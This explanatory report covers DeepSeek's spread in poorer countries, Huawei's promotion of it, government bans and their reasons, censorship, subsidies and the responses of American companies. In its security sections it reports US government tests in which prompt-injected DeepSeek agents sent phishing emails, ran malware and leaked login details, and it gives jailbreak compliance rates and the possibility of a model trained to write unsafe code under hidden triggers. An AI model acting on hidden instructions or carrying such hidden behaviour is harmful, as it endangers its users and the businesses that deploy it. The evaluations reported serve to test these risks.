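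*DeepSeek R1* (Quansah, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that African developers could adapt the model to languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Amharic and build services for finance, health care and education. It also warns that Africa lacks much of what this requires, including computing power, data centers and research labs. The article came out two months after R1's release, so it describes an opportunity rather than what developers had already done.

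Some real products exist, but few clearly depend on DeepSeek. The Ugandan farming service Sunflower runs on Qwen. ADF Magazine reports that Kenyan startups use DeepSeek or Qwen to analyze economic data and assess investment risks, but it does not name them or specify how many use each model. In China, Tencent's Yuanbao uses R1, and Huawei's cloud business and the AI company SiliconFlow offer DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to ABI Research's *DeepSeek Ignites Buzz for Chinese AI Ecosystem*.

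Open weights also protect a company from losing access to a model. DeepSeek can't withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can close a developer's account, as happened to the Belarusian users. Sidney Essendi, a Kenyan AI strategist quoted in ADF Magazine, worries about depending on foreign providers that can interrupt their services. Running R1 locally would reduce that risk, though a company would still depend on DeepSeek for new versions.

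Some African companies want open-weight models but not Chinese ones. James Ong'ang'a, who founded the Kenyan education company LoHo Learning, told Bloomberg that his company avoids DeepSeek because the Chinese government can access the user data DeepSeek stores. That objection applies to DeepSeek's own service, since a company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send data to China. But Ong'ang'a prefers Western open-weight models that run on local devices, and DeepSeek's open license alone doesn't give it an advantage over those.

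Open weights could matter more in Russia in future because of an AI law adopted in July 2026, though the law can't explain DeepSeek's popularity there in 2025. It lets "national" AI models include foreign components only if those components are open-source, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. A Russian company might therefore be able to build a national model on DeepSeek's weights but not on a closed American model. The details depend on later regulations, and the law's general provisions took effect only on 1 September 2026, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law*.

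Microsoft cannot see most local use of the weights, a problem that also applies to developer prices. The weights may still have made the chatbot more popular indirectly, through publicity and goodwill among programmers, but nobody has measured this.

### Huawei and distribution in Africa

Microsoft writes that DeepSeek, Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted the platform in Africa through partnerships, outreach and "integration with telecom services". It cites an October 2025 Bloomberg article by Rai, Prinsloo and Nyambura, *China's DeepSeek Is Beating Out OpenAI and Google in Africa*.

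The article has good evidence of Huawei's sales efforts. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Surge in Africa Reveals China's AI Power Grab* reproduces its opening, which describes a presentation in Nairobi to executives from African tech companies. Harrison Li, the chief solutions architect for Huawei Cloud in sub-Saharan Africa, told them that DeepSeek could match OpenAI at a fraction of the cost and run on cheaper hardware. Huawei was selling access to DeepSeek together with its own storage and cloud computing, which is a practical way for a startup that can't afford a server for R1 to use the model.

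Rai and colleagues think Huawei is making a long-term bid for customers, influence and data in Africa, since the continent's digital economy is too small to promise large profits soon. That strategy would make sense, but this is an interpretation of Huawei's motives and doesn't show how many customers the company has won.

A second documented offer is in South Africa, where Huawei Cloud announced at a Johannesburg workshop in May 2025 that customers could use its DeepSeek service, according to ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud + DeepSeek set to transform SA organisations* (2025). The announcement, which came from Huawei's own press office, mentions "significant interest" from South African organizations but gives no sales or user numbers.

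There is much less evidence for the telecom claim. Microsoft doesn't name any phone company that offers DeepSeek, or any country where one does. Huawei and ZTE have built many of Africa's mobile networks, but those networks carry ChatGPT traffic just as well as DeepSeek traffic. In 2024, China and African governments agreed on 20 digital infrastructure projects for 2025 to 2027, according to *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*. They made that plan before R1 existed, so it isn't evidence of a deal to distribute DeepSeek.

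DeepSeek may also have spread through phones. Desmarais writes that Microsoft's report describes DeepSeek as the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, but the report contains no such statement. EMARKETER writes more cautiously that DeepSeek "appears preloaded or deeply integrated" on some of these phones. Huawei sells few phones in Africa compared with Transsion, another Chinese company, so a default on Huawei phones would reach a limited number of people there. It would also have little direct effect on Microsoft's data, which come mostly from Windows computers.

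The known promotion of DeepSeek doesn't closely match where it is used most. Huawei promoted it in Kenya and South Africa, but the three African countries among the ten with the highest DeepSeek shares are Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Eritrea. Huawei may have been just as active there without press coverage. But it was selling cloud services to companies, and Bloomberg's *Why African Startups Are Embracing DeepSeek* also describes a pitch to startups. Neither would directly lead individuals, such as students, to use DeepSeek's website.

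Microsoft's data also don't support the Bloomberg headline. DeepSeek's share doesn't exceed 18% in any African country, so it can't be ahead of its American rivals combined. It could be ahead of them among startups, but confirming that would require a count of startups by the models they use.

### Countries that do not fit

Microsoft finds minimal use of DeepSeek in South Korea and Israel, even though it is free there too and developers can download the same weights. It attributes this to popular alternatives. South Korea is ChatGPT's second-largest market for paid subscriptions, so many people there would rather pay for an American chatbot than use a free Chinese one. Government restrictions may also have discouraged some South Koreans from trying DeepSeek.

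OpenAI leaves Venezuela off its list of supported countries, but Venezuela is not among the ten countries with the highest DeepSeek shares. This counts against the view that DeepSeek succeeds wherever ChatGPT is missing. Google does include Venezuela in its list for developers, so a single major American rival may be enough to limit DeepSeek's share. Alternatively, Microsoft may have had too little data to estimate a share there.

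DeepSeek may have struggled in South Korea and Israel because people were already used to other chatbots or because they could afford to pay for them. Both countries are rich and had many AI users early on, so it is hard to separate the two explanations. Hong Kong would be a better test because it is rich but missing from OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported locations. A high DeepSeek share there would suggest that access matters more than price, but Microsoft's January report gives exact shares for only four countries and none for Hong Kong.

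DeepSeek's popularity in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe is harder to explain, because roughly one AI user in six there chose it even though free American chatbots were also available. Few people there may have settled on a chatbot when R1 became famous in early 2025. Someone trying AI for the first time that year would have heard about both DeepSeek and ChatGPT, while most South Korean users already had a favorite. OpenAI may also have added some African countries to its list only recently, which would have given ChatGPT less time to become established. Microsoft could test the first explanation by comparing the chatbots that new and existing users choose, but it has not published one.

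## Which governments restrict DeepSeek, and for what reasons?

Italy has ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, which in effect bans the chatbot there. Taiwan, Australia, South Korea, the Czech Republic and the United States have barred it from some or all government systems, but people in those places can still use it privately. The usual reason is that DeepSeek stores conversations in China, where the authorities can demand access to them. Running DeepSeek's weights on a private server avoids this problem, but concerns about censorship and weak safeguards remain.

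| Date | Who acted | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's privacy regulator | Data-protection order against DeepSeek | No known end |
| January and February 2025 | Texas, New York, Virginia | Bans on state devices | No known end |
| 3 February 2025 | Taiwan | Ban in government departments | No known end |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Ban on government devices and systems | No known end |
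| February 2025 | Three South Korean ministries | Block on government computers | No known end |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator | Halt to new downloads of the app | Ended 28 April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Berlin's privacy regulator | Request that Apple and Google remove the app | No known removal |
| July 2025 | Czech Republic | Ban in state administration | No known end |
| December 2025 | US Congress | Ban for the Pentagon, its contractors and intelligence systems | In force, with waivers |
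| 24 July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | Ban on purchase and use by civilian agencies | In force, with exceptions |

### Bans on government devices and purchases

Most of the early bans came within weeks of R1's release. Australia cited an "unacceptable risk" to national security and said DeepSeek's Chinese origin was not the reason, according to Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek racing ahead with innovation leaving data protection compliance in the dust* (2025). South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries were worried about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

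American restrictions began with individual agencies and states. The Navy reportedly told its members not to use DeepSeek, and parts of the Commerce Department banned its apps and websites on work devices, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. Virginia's order covered anyone on a state-run wireless network, not just state devices. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas also proposed banning other Chinese models from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

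Congress restricted the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek in the annual defense law in December 2025. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer. The ban also covers AI from companies that High-Flyer funds or supports, or in which it owns at least 20%. Contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon work but can use it for other customers. The secretary of defense can waive the ban for research, testing, military operations and critical tasks. For other Chinese AI companies, the secretary only has to consider a ban.

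The rule for intelligence agencies is narrower. It requires them to remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from their national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Read literally, that may not cover DeepSeek's model weights running on an isolated government server, which the Pentagon rule clearly covers.

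The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the restrictions to civilian agencies with an order dated 24 July 2026, which it published on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove those they already have.

Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. An agency must give a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential service, and the government's cybersecurity agency decides. Senate bill S.765 would also require executive agencies to remove the DeepSeek app, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, but the DHS order already requires most of this.

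The restrictions are hardest to enforce on third-party products built with DeepSeek. A software company might build a coding assistant on R1's weights, train it further and sell it under another name. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that such products are difficult to trace. Agencies would probably have to rely on what their suppliers tell them.

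Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny found no response from DeepSeek in the notice or in TechCrunch's report on it.

### Data-protection orders and requests to app stores

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied within two days that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply "completely insufficient" and imposed its order the same day, Lewis Silkin reports.

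DeepSeek's legal argument was weak because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it, and Italians could use DeepSeek's chatbot. Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, describes the restriction as definitive, so it has no expiry date. It is narrower than a ban on DeepSeek's technology. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) names the two Chinese companies that run the service, so it gives an Italian university no reason to stop running R1 on its own computers.

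South Korea's measure is the only one in the table known to have ended. DeepSeek halted new downloads there in February 2025 on the advice of the privacy regulator, but people who already had the app could keep using it. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data abroad without consent, including users' questions, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy to address the regulator's objections, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

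Germany has not banned the app. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported it to Apple and Google as illegal content, arguing that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was adequately protected in China. EU law requires the two companies to review such a report, but they decide for themselves whether to remove the app.

### Data stored in China

DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it keeps user data in China, where the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. If a civil servant pastes a draft contract into the chatbot, DeepSeek could therefore have to give it to the Chinese government.

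DHS warns that prompts "may" transfer sensitive data to China and that the data "could" produce useful intelligence about Americans, but governments have not shown that this has happened. The risk is a reasonable basis for a rule about government documents, because a government would rarely find out that an intelligence service had read them. The warnings are much weaker evidence that an ordinary user has been harmed.

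DHS also objects that DeepSeek collects personal details when people create accounts and may track their devices. American chatbots collect account details and conversations too. The main difference is which government can demand the data. An American agency has good reason to prefer a company under American law, while a ministry in Ethiopia would be dealing with a foreign company in either case.

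### Security flaws

The security concerns about the app itself are more concrete. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. The following month, another security company, NowSecure, found that the iPhone app sent some data without encryption, so someone on the same network could read it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, Virginia also cited unencrypted data as a reason for its ban.

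DHS cites a NowSecure analysis for its statement that DeepSeek's iPhone app has "multiple critical vulnerabilities". If this is the analysis from February 2025, it was 17 months old when DHS signed the order. A company can fix such flaws in an update, so the analysis is weak evidence about the app in late 2026.

DHS adds that the models themselves "may contain malware", though it does not claim to have found any. Weights do not run as a program on their own, but the files and software that come with a model can carry malicious code. Hidden behavior is harder to rule out, because a developer could train a model to write unsafe code in certain situations and nobody can reliably find such behavior by inspecting the weights.

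### The American government's tests

The most detailed official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results:

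| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | Best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |
| Hijacked agents | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to follow the attacker |
| Harmful requests with a jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94%, American models 8% |
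| Misleading Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many |

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the model weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's own service. The problems it found therefore affect people who download the models, even if they run them on a private server.

An attacker hijacks an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks such as sorting email, by hiding an instruction in something the agent will read. In a later test of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. In the simulated DeepSeek test, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. NIST's announcement gives only the ratio of 12 to 1, not the underlying rates. Rates of 1% and 12% would give the same ratio as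 8% and 96%, but the risk to a business would be very different.

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards. According to the announcement, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap is too wide to result from a few unlucky questions. But CAISI used a well-known technique, and developers often train their models to resist those, so the American models could do worse against a new one. Answers to malicious requests also aren't always useful.

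CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to say that "American AI dominates". The political framing doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI has since published a result that favors DeepSeek.

That result came from its test of a newer model, V4 Pro. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that in September 2025 an American model, GPT-5 mini, was cheaper than DeepSeek's model. By May 2026, however, CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

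CAISI also found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity. DeepSeek had estimated a gap of only about two months from its own tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have prepared for those two. V4 Pro was close to the leaders on most of the mathematics and science tests.

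The V4 Pro evaluation did not cover hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship, so the official security figures describe models that DeepSeek has since replaced. The research organization FAR.AI did test V4 Pro's safeguards, and it reports in *Security Stress Test* that one fixed piece of text can get the model to comply with many different harmful requests.

In a *Nature* paper published two weeks before CAISI's first evaluation, DeepSeek's researchers rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and similar to that of GPT-4o. They reported better results when they added DeepSeek's "risk control system", a set of filters around the model. The filters are part of the hosted service, so a company that downloads the weights has to supply its own.

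### Censored and slanted answers

Researchers have found censorship both in DeepSeek's service and in the models. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers tested the service in February and March 2025 by asking R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics, each described as a social issue in China. They then repeated the requests without mentioning China to see how much the reference mattered. For some requests, the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". That message could come from a filter outside the model, which people who run the weights themselves would not encounter.

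Other censorship is in the model's weights. *R1dacted* (2025) examines R1 running locally, without DeepSeek's filters, and still finds refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The researchers also gave 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training, and V3 censored 13.4% of them. This suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship when it turned V3 into R1, though the comparison is biased against R1 because the researchers chose prompts that R1 tends to censor.

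How much Chinese government messaging a user sees can depend on the language. In November 2025, CAISI measured how often models agreed with Chinese government talking points. R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested, agreeing with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored similarly in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. If DeepSeek's models follow the same pattern, a user in Cairo or Harare will see fewer of these talking points than one in Beijing. CAISI tested only for the Chinese government's views, so its scores don't measure whether American models slant their answers in other ways.

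DeepSeek's censorship does not affect the answers to most everyday questions, such as a farmer's question about maize disease. But a student in Zimbabwe who asks about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square massacre may get a different answer than an uncensored model would give, and might not realize that anything is missing.

Developers can remove much of the censorship. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have done so by editing or compressing the weights, without retraining the model from scratch. The groups report that the edited models answer sensitive questions and do almost as well as before on standard tests. Removing the censorship takes skill and computing power, so a small company that downloads the original weights will usually get the censorship too.

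### The app compared with the weights

Governments often write about "DeepSeek" as one thing, but their objections apply differently to the chatbot and to the model.

| Objection | DeepSeek's app | Weights on one's own server |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Applies | Does not apply if the server is properly isolated |
| Flaws in the app | Applies until DeepSeek fixes them | Does not apply |
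| Filters on political answers | Applies | Does not apply |
| Censorship in the model | Applies | Applies unless someone retrains or edits it |
| Hijacked agents | Little risk in ordinary chat | Applies if the model can read outside text and take actions |
| Weak safeguards against misuse | Partly offset by DeepSeek's filters | Applies more strongly |

Running the model privately solves the privacy problem but can make misuse easier. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* warns that the owner can delete the safeguards, and DeepSeek can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The same is true of any open-weight model, including American ones such as gpt-oss. A ban on government devices doesn't prevent this misuse, since a criminal who wants an unrestricted model is unlikely to run it on a government device.

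Microsoft itself treats the DeepSeek app differently from the model's weights. Brad Smith told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that Microsoft does not let its employees use the app, because their data could go to China and Chinese propaganda could influence the answers. Microsoft had been selling access to R1 on its Azure cloud since January of that year, but there the model runs on Microsoft's computers and customers' questions do not go to DeepSeek.

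Smith's concern about propaganda is harder to address, because some of the censorship is in the model's weights. In April 2025, Microsoft released a retrained version of R1 that answers many of the questions the original refuses, effectively admitting that hosting alone was not enough. Microsoft also has commercial reasons for both decisions, since it earns money when customers use R1 on Azure and DeepSeek's app competes with Copilot.

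The American and Czech restrictions differ in scope. The Czech cybersecurity agency's July 2025 warning exempted DeepSeek's open models when people run them locally without contacting its servers. The DHS order covers products that other companies build with DeepSeek, even if no data leaves the United States. DHS's main argument, about data in China, doesn't justify that part of the order. The risk of hijacking might justify it, especially for agents with access to government email, and CAISI's figures support it better than the unproven possibility of malware does.

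### Developing countries

India's finance ministry told its staff in January 2025 not to use AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. At about the same time, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to deal with privacy concerns.

Together, these decisions treat sending government data abroad as the risk, whichever country receives it. This is more consistent than banning DeepSeek while letting civil servants put the same documents into an American chatbot. But it requires servers that can run a large model, which India has and many African countries do not. Officials in those countries have to choose between two foreign services or use neither.

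No African government appears to have banned DeepSeek, but African officials don't necessarily consider it safe. Some governments have no detailed rules for AI at work, and a privacy regulator with few staff may have more urgent cases than a chatbot that about 1% of adults use. In Belarus, Russia, Cuba and Iran, a ban would also remove one of the few well-known foreign chatbots that people can use without a VPN.

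### Did the restrictions slow DeepSeek's spread?

These restrictions probably had little direct effect on the number of users. None of the governments in the table is in one of the ten countries where DeepSeek's share is highest, and most of them restricted only their own staff. The US federal government has roughly 2 million civilian employees, less than 1% of working-age Americans, and these employees can still use DeepSeek on their own phones.

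Few US federal workers seem to have wanted to use DeepSeek at work. The Department of Agriculture knew of only one attempt to open it on its systems in early 2025, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. Some agencies already blocked unapproved AI services, so employees may not have tried.

An effect would be easier to detect in Italy and South Korea, because their measures applied to the general public. But Microsoft describes DeepSeek use as low throughout Europe, including in countries with no order against it, so a low share in Italy would be weak evidence that its order had an effect. South Korea halted downloads for ten weeks, just when R1 was getting the most attention. Many people who would have started using DeepSeek could have settled on ChatGPT instead. Microsoft could check this by publishing weekly figures for South Korea and for Japan,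 where downloads continued.

The first wave of bans didn't stop developers from downloading DeepSeek's models. NIST reports that downloads from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, the months when most of the device bans began. The starting point was low, since R1 came out only that January, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

The DHS order could have a larger effect on software companies than on government employees. A company that sells the same product to federal agencies and private customers may remove DeepSeek from both versions, because maintaining two is expensive. That would reduce use of DeepSeek's weights outside government, including in other countries where the company sells its software.

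## How have American companies and the US government responded to DeepSeek's spread?

In January 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Financial Times that China now had competitive open models and that state subsidies let Chinese companies undercut American ones. Since 2025, American companies have offered paid plans for free, released open-weight models and promised to invest in poorer countries. The US government has set up a program to promote exports of American AI. It is unclear whether any of this has reduced DeepSeek's use, because Microsoft has not published newer figures for DeepSeek's share of the market.

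### Smith's warning

Smith called for international development banks to invest in emerging markets to keep China from extending its lead, according to heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets*. He also wanted light regulation and practical export controls, but not public money for American AI companies themselves. Development-bank money could still benefit Microsoft, for example if a bank helped pay for an African data center that Microsoft ran or sold services from.

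Smith repeated the warning in February at a summit in New Delhi. He told CNBC that American companies should "worry a little bit" about Chinese subsidies, according to Invezz's *Microsoft's Brad Smith sounds alarm on China's state-backed AI push* (2026). He compared AI to telecom equipment, where competition from Huawei and ZTE drove some American companies out of business and put Ericsson and Nokia on the defensive. This time he said companies would have to compete "with the support of our governments", according to TechRadar's *I do think we always have to think about, maybe even worry*.

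Smith had already made the Huawei comparison in a blog post at the start of January 2025, about two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. The comparison has limits, because a software developer can switch to another AI model fairly easily, while a phone company needs years and a lot of money to replace thousands of Huawei antennas.

Microsoft competes for the customers that Smith is worried about losing, since it sells cloud computing and Copilot in the same countries.

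### Do subsidies explain DeepSeek's prices?

China does subsidize AI. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes the national investment funds in the first three rows of the table. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* covers the computing vouchers, and investingLive's *China offers big power subsidies to boost local AI chips* (2025) covers the electricity discounts.

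| Support | Size | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Young companies, from computing to applications |
| National venture capital fund, launched within a year | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Young companies in AI, chips, biopharma and other fields |
| Three rounds of the national chip fund | 687 billion yuan ($98 billion) | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
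| Shanghai's computing vouchers | 600 million yuan ($84 million) | Small and medium-sized companies, for up to 80% of rental fees |
| Electricity discounts in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Up to 50% of the cost | Data centers that use Chinese AI chips |

Most of this money is investment rather than a subsidy that lowers chatbot prices. RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* finds that tight local budgets have left less room for direct subsidies since about 2021, so the state relies more on investment funds, credit and tax incentives. The United States also supports its chip industry. A 2022 law provides $52.7 billion, slightly more than the latest round of China's chip fund.

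According to investingLive, China had banned purchases of Nvidia's AI chips, and the domestic replacements used more power. The electricity discounts partly offset the resulting higher power costs, but they exclude data centers that still run on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reported using Nvidia chips to serve its models in early 2025, so the discounts can't explain its prices then.

DeepSeek's engineering also helped keep its prices low. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, roughly 6%, for each word or piece of a word it produces. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the computing needed per answer. DeepSeek also compressed the information a model must keep in memory during a conversation, so each chip can serve more users.

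In March 2025 DeepSeek published its costs for one day of running V3 and R1. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would have cost $87,072. Charging R1's full price for all the text the models processed would have brought in $562,027. Actual revenue was much lower, since the chatbot is free and V3 was cheaper than R1, but about a sixth of that $562,027 would have covered the chip costs. These are the company's own numbers and leave out salaries and research, though they don't depend on subsidized computing, because $2 an hour was a normal commercial rate.

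Because the weights of DeepSeek's R1 are public, American cloud companies can run it without any Chinese subsidy, and some have charged about as little as DeepSeek did. American companies have also sometimes matched DeepSeek's prices with their own models, though DeepSeek cost less in the US government's latest tests.

Chip shortages seem to have encouraged this efficiency. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), describes how Chinese companies responded to export restrictions with their own innovations. But the restrictions also created extra work. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin points to the engineering time Chinese labs spend adapting models to domestic chips.

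Subsidies may matter more because they increase competition among Chinese companies. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and Wang writes that the resulting price war cut what developers pay by more than 90%. State money helped create too many companies and data centers, and some of the data centers ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity. Companies that can't make money at home then look for customers abroad. Wang compares this to electric cars, where about 400 of 500 Chinese ventures closed and the survivors became very competitive exporters.

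RAND's *Full Stack* concludes that innovation by private companies, with help from the state, accounts for most of the growth of Chinese AI. That fits DeepSeek's early history, since a private hedge fund financed the company. Smith's claim is reasonable for the Chinese industry as a whole, but there is little evidence that subsidies made DeepSeek cheap in 2025.

The claim could become more accurate. State-owned China Mobile and China Telecom invested in DeepSeek's latest funding round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The round reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion according to The Information, and valued DeepSeek at about $92 billion. China Mobile provided 7.7% of the money, or about $1.2 billion, for a stake of about 1.3%. Private companies such as Tencent put in more. With this much cash,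 DeepSeek could sell below cost for years, though its American rivals could do the same.

### Free plans from American companies

The largest giveaways have been in India. OpenAI launched a cheaper plan there, ChatGPT Go, in August 2025 for 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. From 4 November, it offered new subscribers a free year. Google gave customers of Jio, India's largest mobile operator, 18 months of its paid Gemini plan, worth 35,100 rupees (about $400). The AI search company Perplexity had already made a similar one-year offer to the 360 million customers of Jio's rival Airtel.

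These companies were probably competing with one another more than with DeepSeek. India is a huge market where all of them can operate, and it isn't among the ten countries with the highest DeepSeek shares. But the offers show that companies can charge very low prices without government support. OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025 and covered the difference with investors' money, while Google can draw on its advertising profits.

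The plans had no obvious effect on how many Indians use AI. In the first quarter of 2026, when the OpenAI and Google offers were both in place, India's AI User Share grew no faster than the rest of the Global South's, excluding China. People who claim a free upgrade are often using the free version already, so they don't add to the total. Microsoft could also be missing new users on phones, which most Jio customers use to go online. A better test will be whether people stay when they have to pay, and OpenAI's first free subscriptions were due to run out in November 2026.

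Google has also given university students in several African countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, a free year of its paid plan. This could reach some of the people most likely to try DeepSeek. The offer doesn't help in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT.

### American open-weight models

President Trump's AI plan called for more American open models, partly because they could become global standards. Two weeks later, in August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one fits on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, about as much as a good laptop has. DeepSeek's full R1 model needs a server with eight expensive chips, so a university in Ghana could run gpt-oss far more easily.

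Chinese models have remained popular with developers. Wang reports that in March 2026 they overtook American models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with roughly 41% of downloads. A month earlier, they had for the first time processed more text than American models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. These figures suggest that gpt-oss was not enough to reverse the trend toward Chinese models, though both sites mainly serve developers and neither figure is specific to poorer countries.

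The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026 briefly unsettled investors in American technology stocks, as R1 had done 18 months earlier. The News International's *Trust, not price, will decide US-China AI race* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that trust would decide the race, not price. But customers don't always have to choose between trust and price, because they can get a Chinese model from an American supplier, as companies that use R1 on Microsoft's cloud do.

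### Microsoft's pledges to poorer countries

On 17 February 2026, Microsoft said it was "on pace" to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to the Global South. It had spent over $10 billion in its last fiscal year, including more than $8 billion on data centers and more than $2 billion on training, grants, donated technology and discounts. Five years at that rate would total $50 billion, so the pledge may not involve any increase.

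| Goal | Target | Progress reported by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | 250 million people, 100 million of them in Africa | 117 million in Africa, worldwide goal apparently met |
| AI skills credentials, in and beyond the Global South | 20 million people by 2028 | – |
| AI skills in India | 20 million people by 2030 | 5.6 million trained in 2025 |
| Training for Indian teachers | 2 million teachers | Program just announced |

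On 24 February, Microsoft published a post titled *Celebrating 250 million*, which suggests that it considers the internet goal met. Its partners include the African companies Cassava Technologies and Mawingu. In its announcement of the $50 billion, Microsoft doesn't say whether the people it has "reached" use the new connections or only live where they are available. The difference matters because, as in Rwanda, people who have coverage don't always go online.

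*Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (Hersey, 2026) reports that Smith himself called the $50 billion "not nearly enough". KION compares it with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft invested in data centers in a single year, more than half of it in the United States. The $8 billion for the Global South, which has four fifths of the world's working-age people, is about a tenth of that $80 billion.

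LINGUA Africa, an initiative for African languages, has $5.5 million from Microsoft and other funders, less than a thousandth of what Microsoft spends each year on data centers in the Global South. Microsoft has also built speech recognition for six Kenyan languages. It works on phones and could help people who can't easily type a question.

Some of these programs also help Microsoft gain customers. A school that receives discounted Microsoft software may later pay full price, and its students learn to use Microsoft's products. The $2 billion is therefore partly marketing spending, though that doesn't make the training less useful.

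### The American export program

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which the department launched that October. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centers, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees, insurance or equity investments.

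The United States also offers public finance to help its companies sell AI abroad, although its support differs in form from China's. This weakens Smith's objection to Chinese subsidies.

In New Delhi in February 2026, the White House's technology director, Michael Kratsios, announced additions to the program, including a Tech Corps through which the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help partner countries use American AI. The volunteers could be more useful than hardware to a health ministry that has a budget for software but nobody to set it up.

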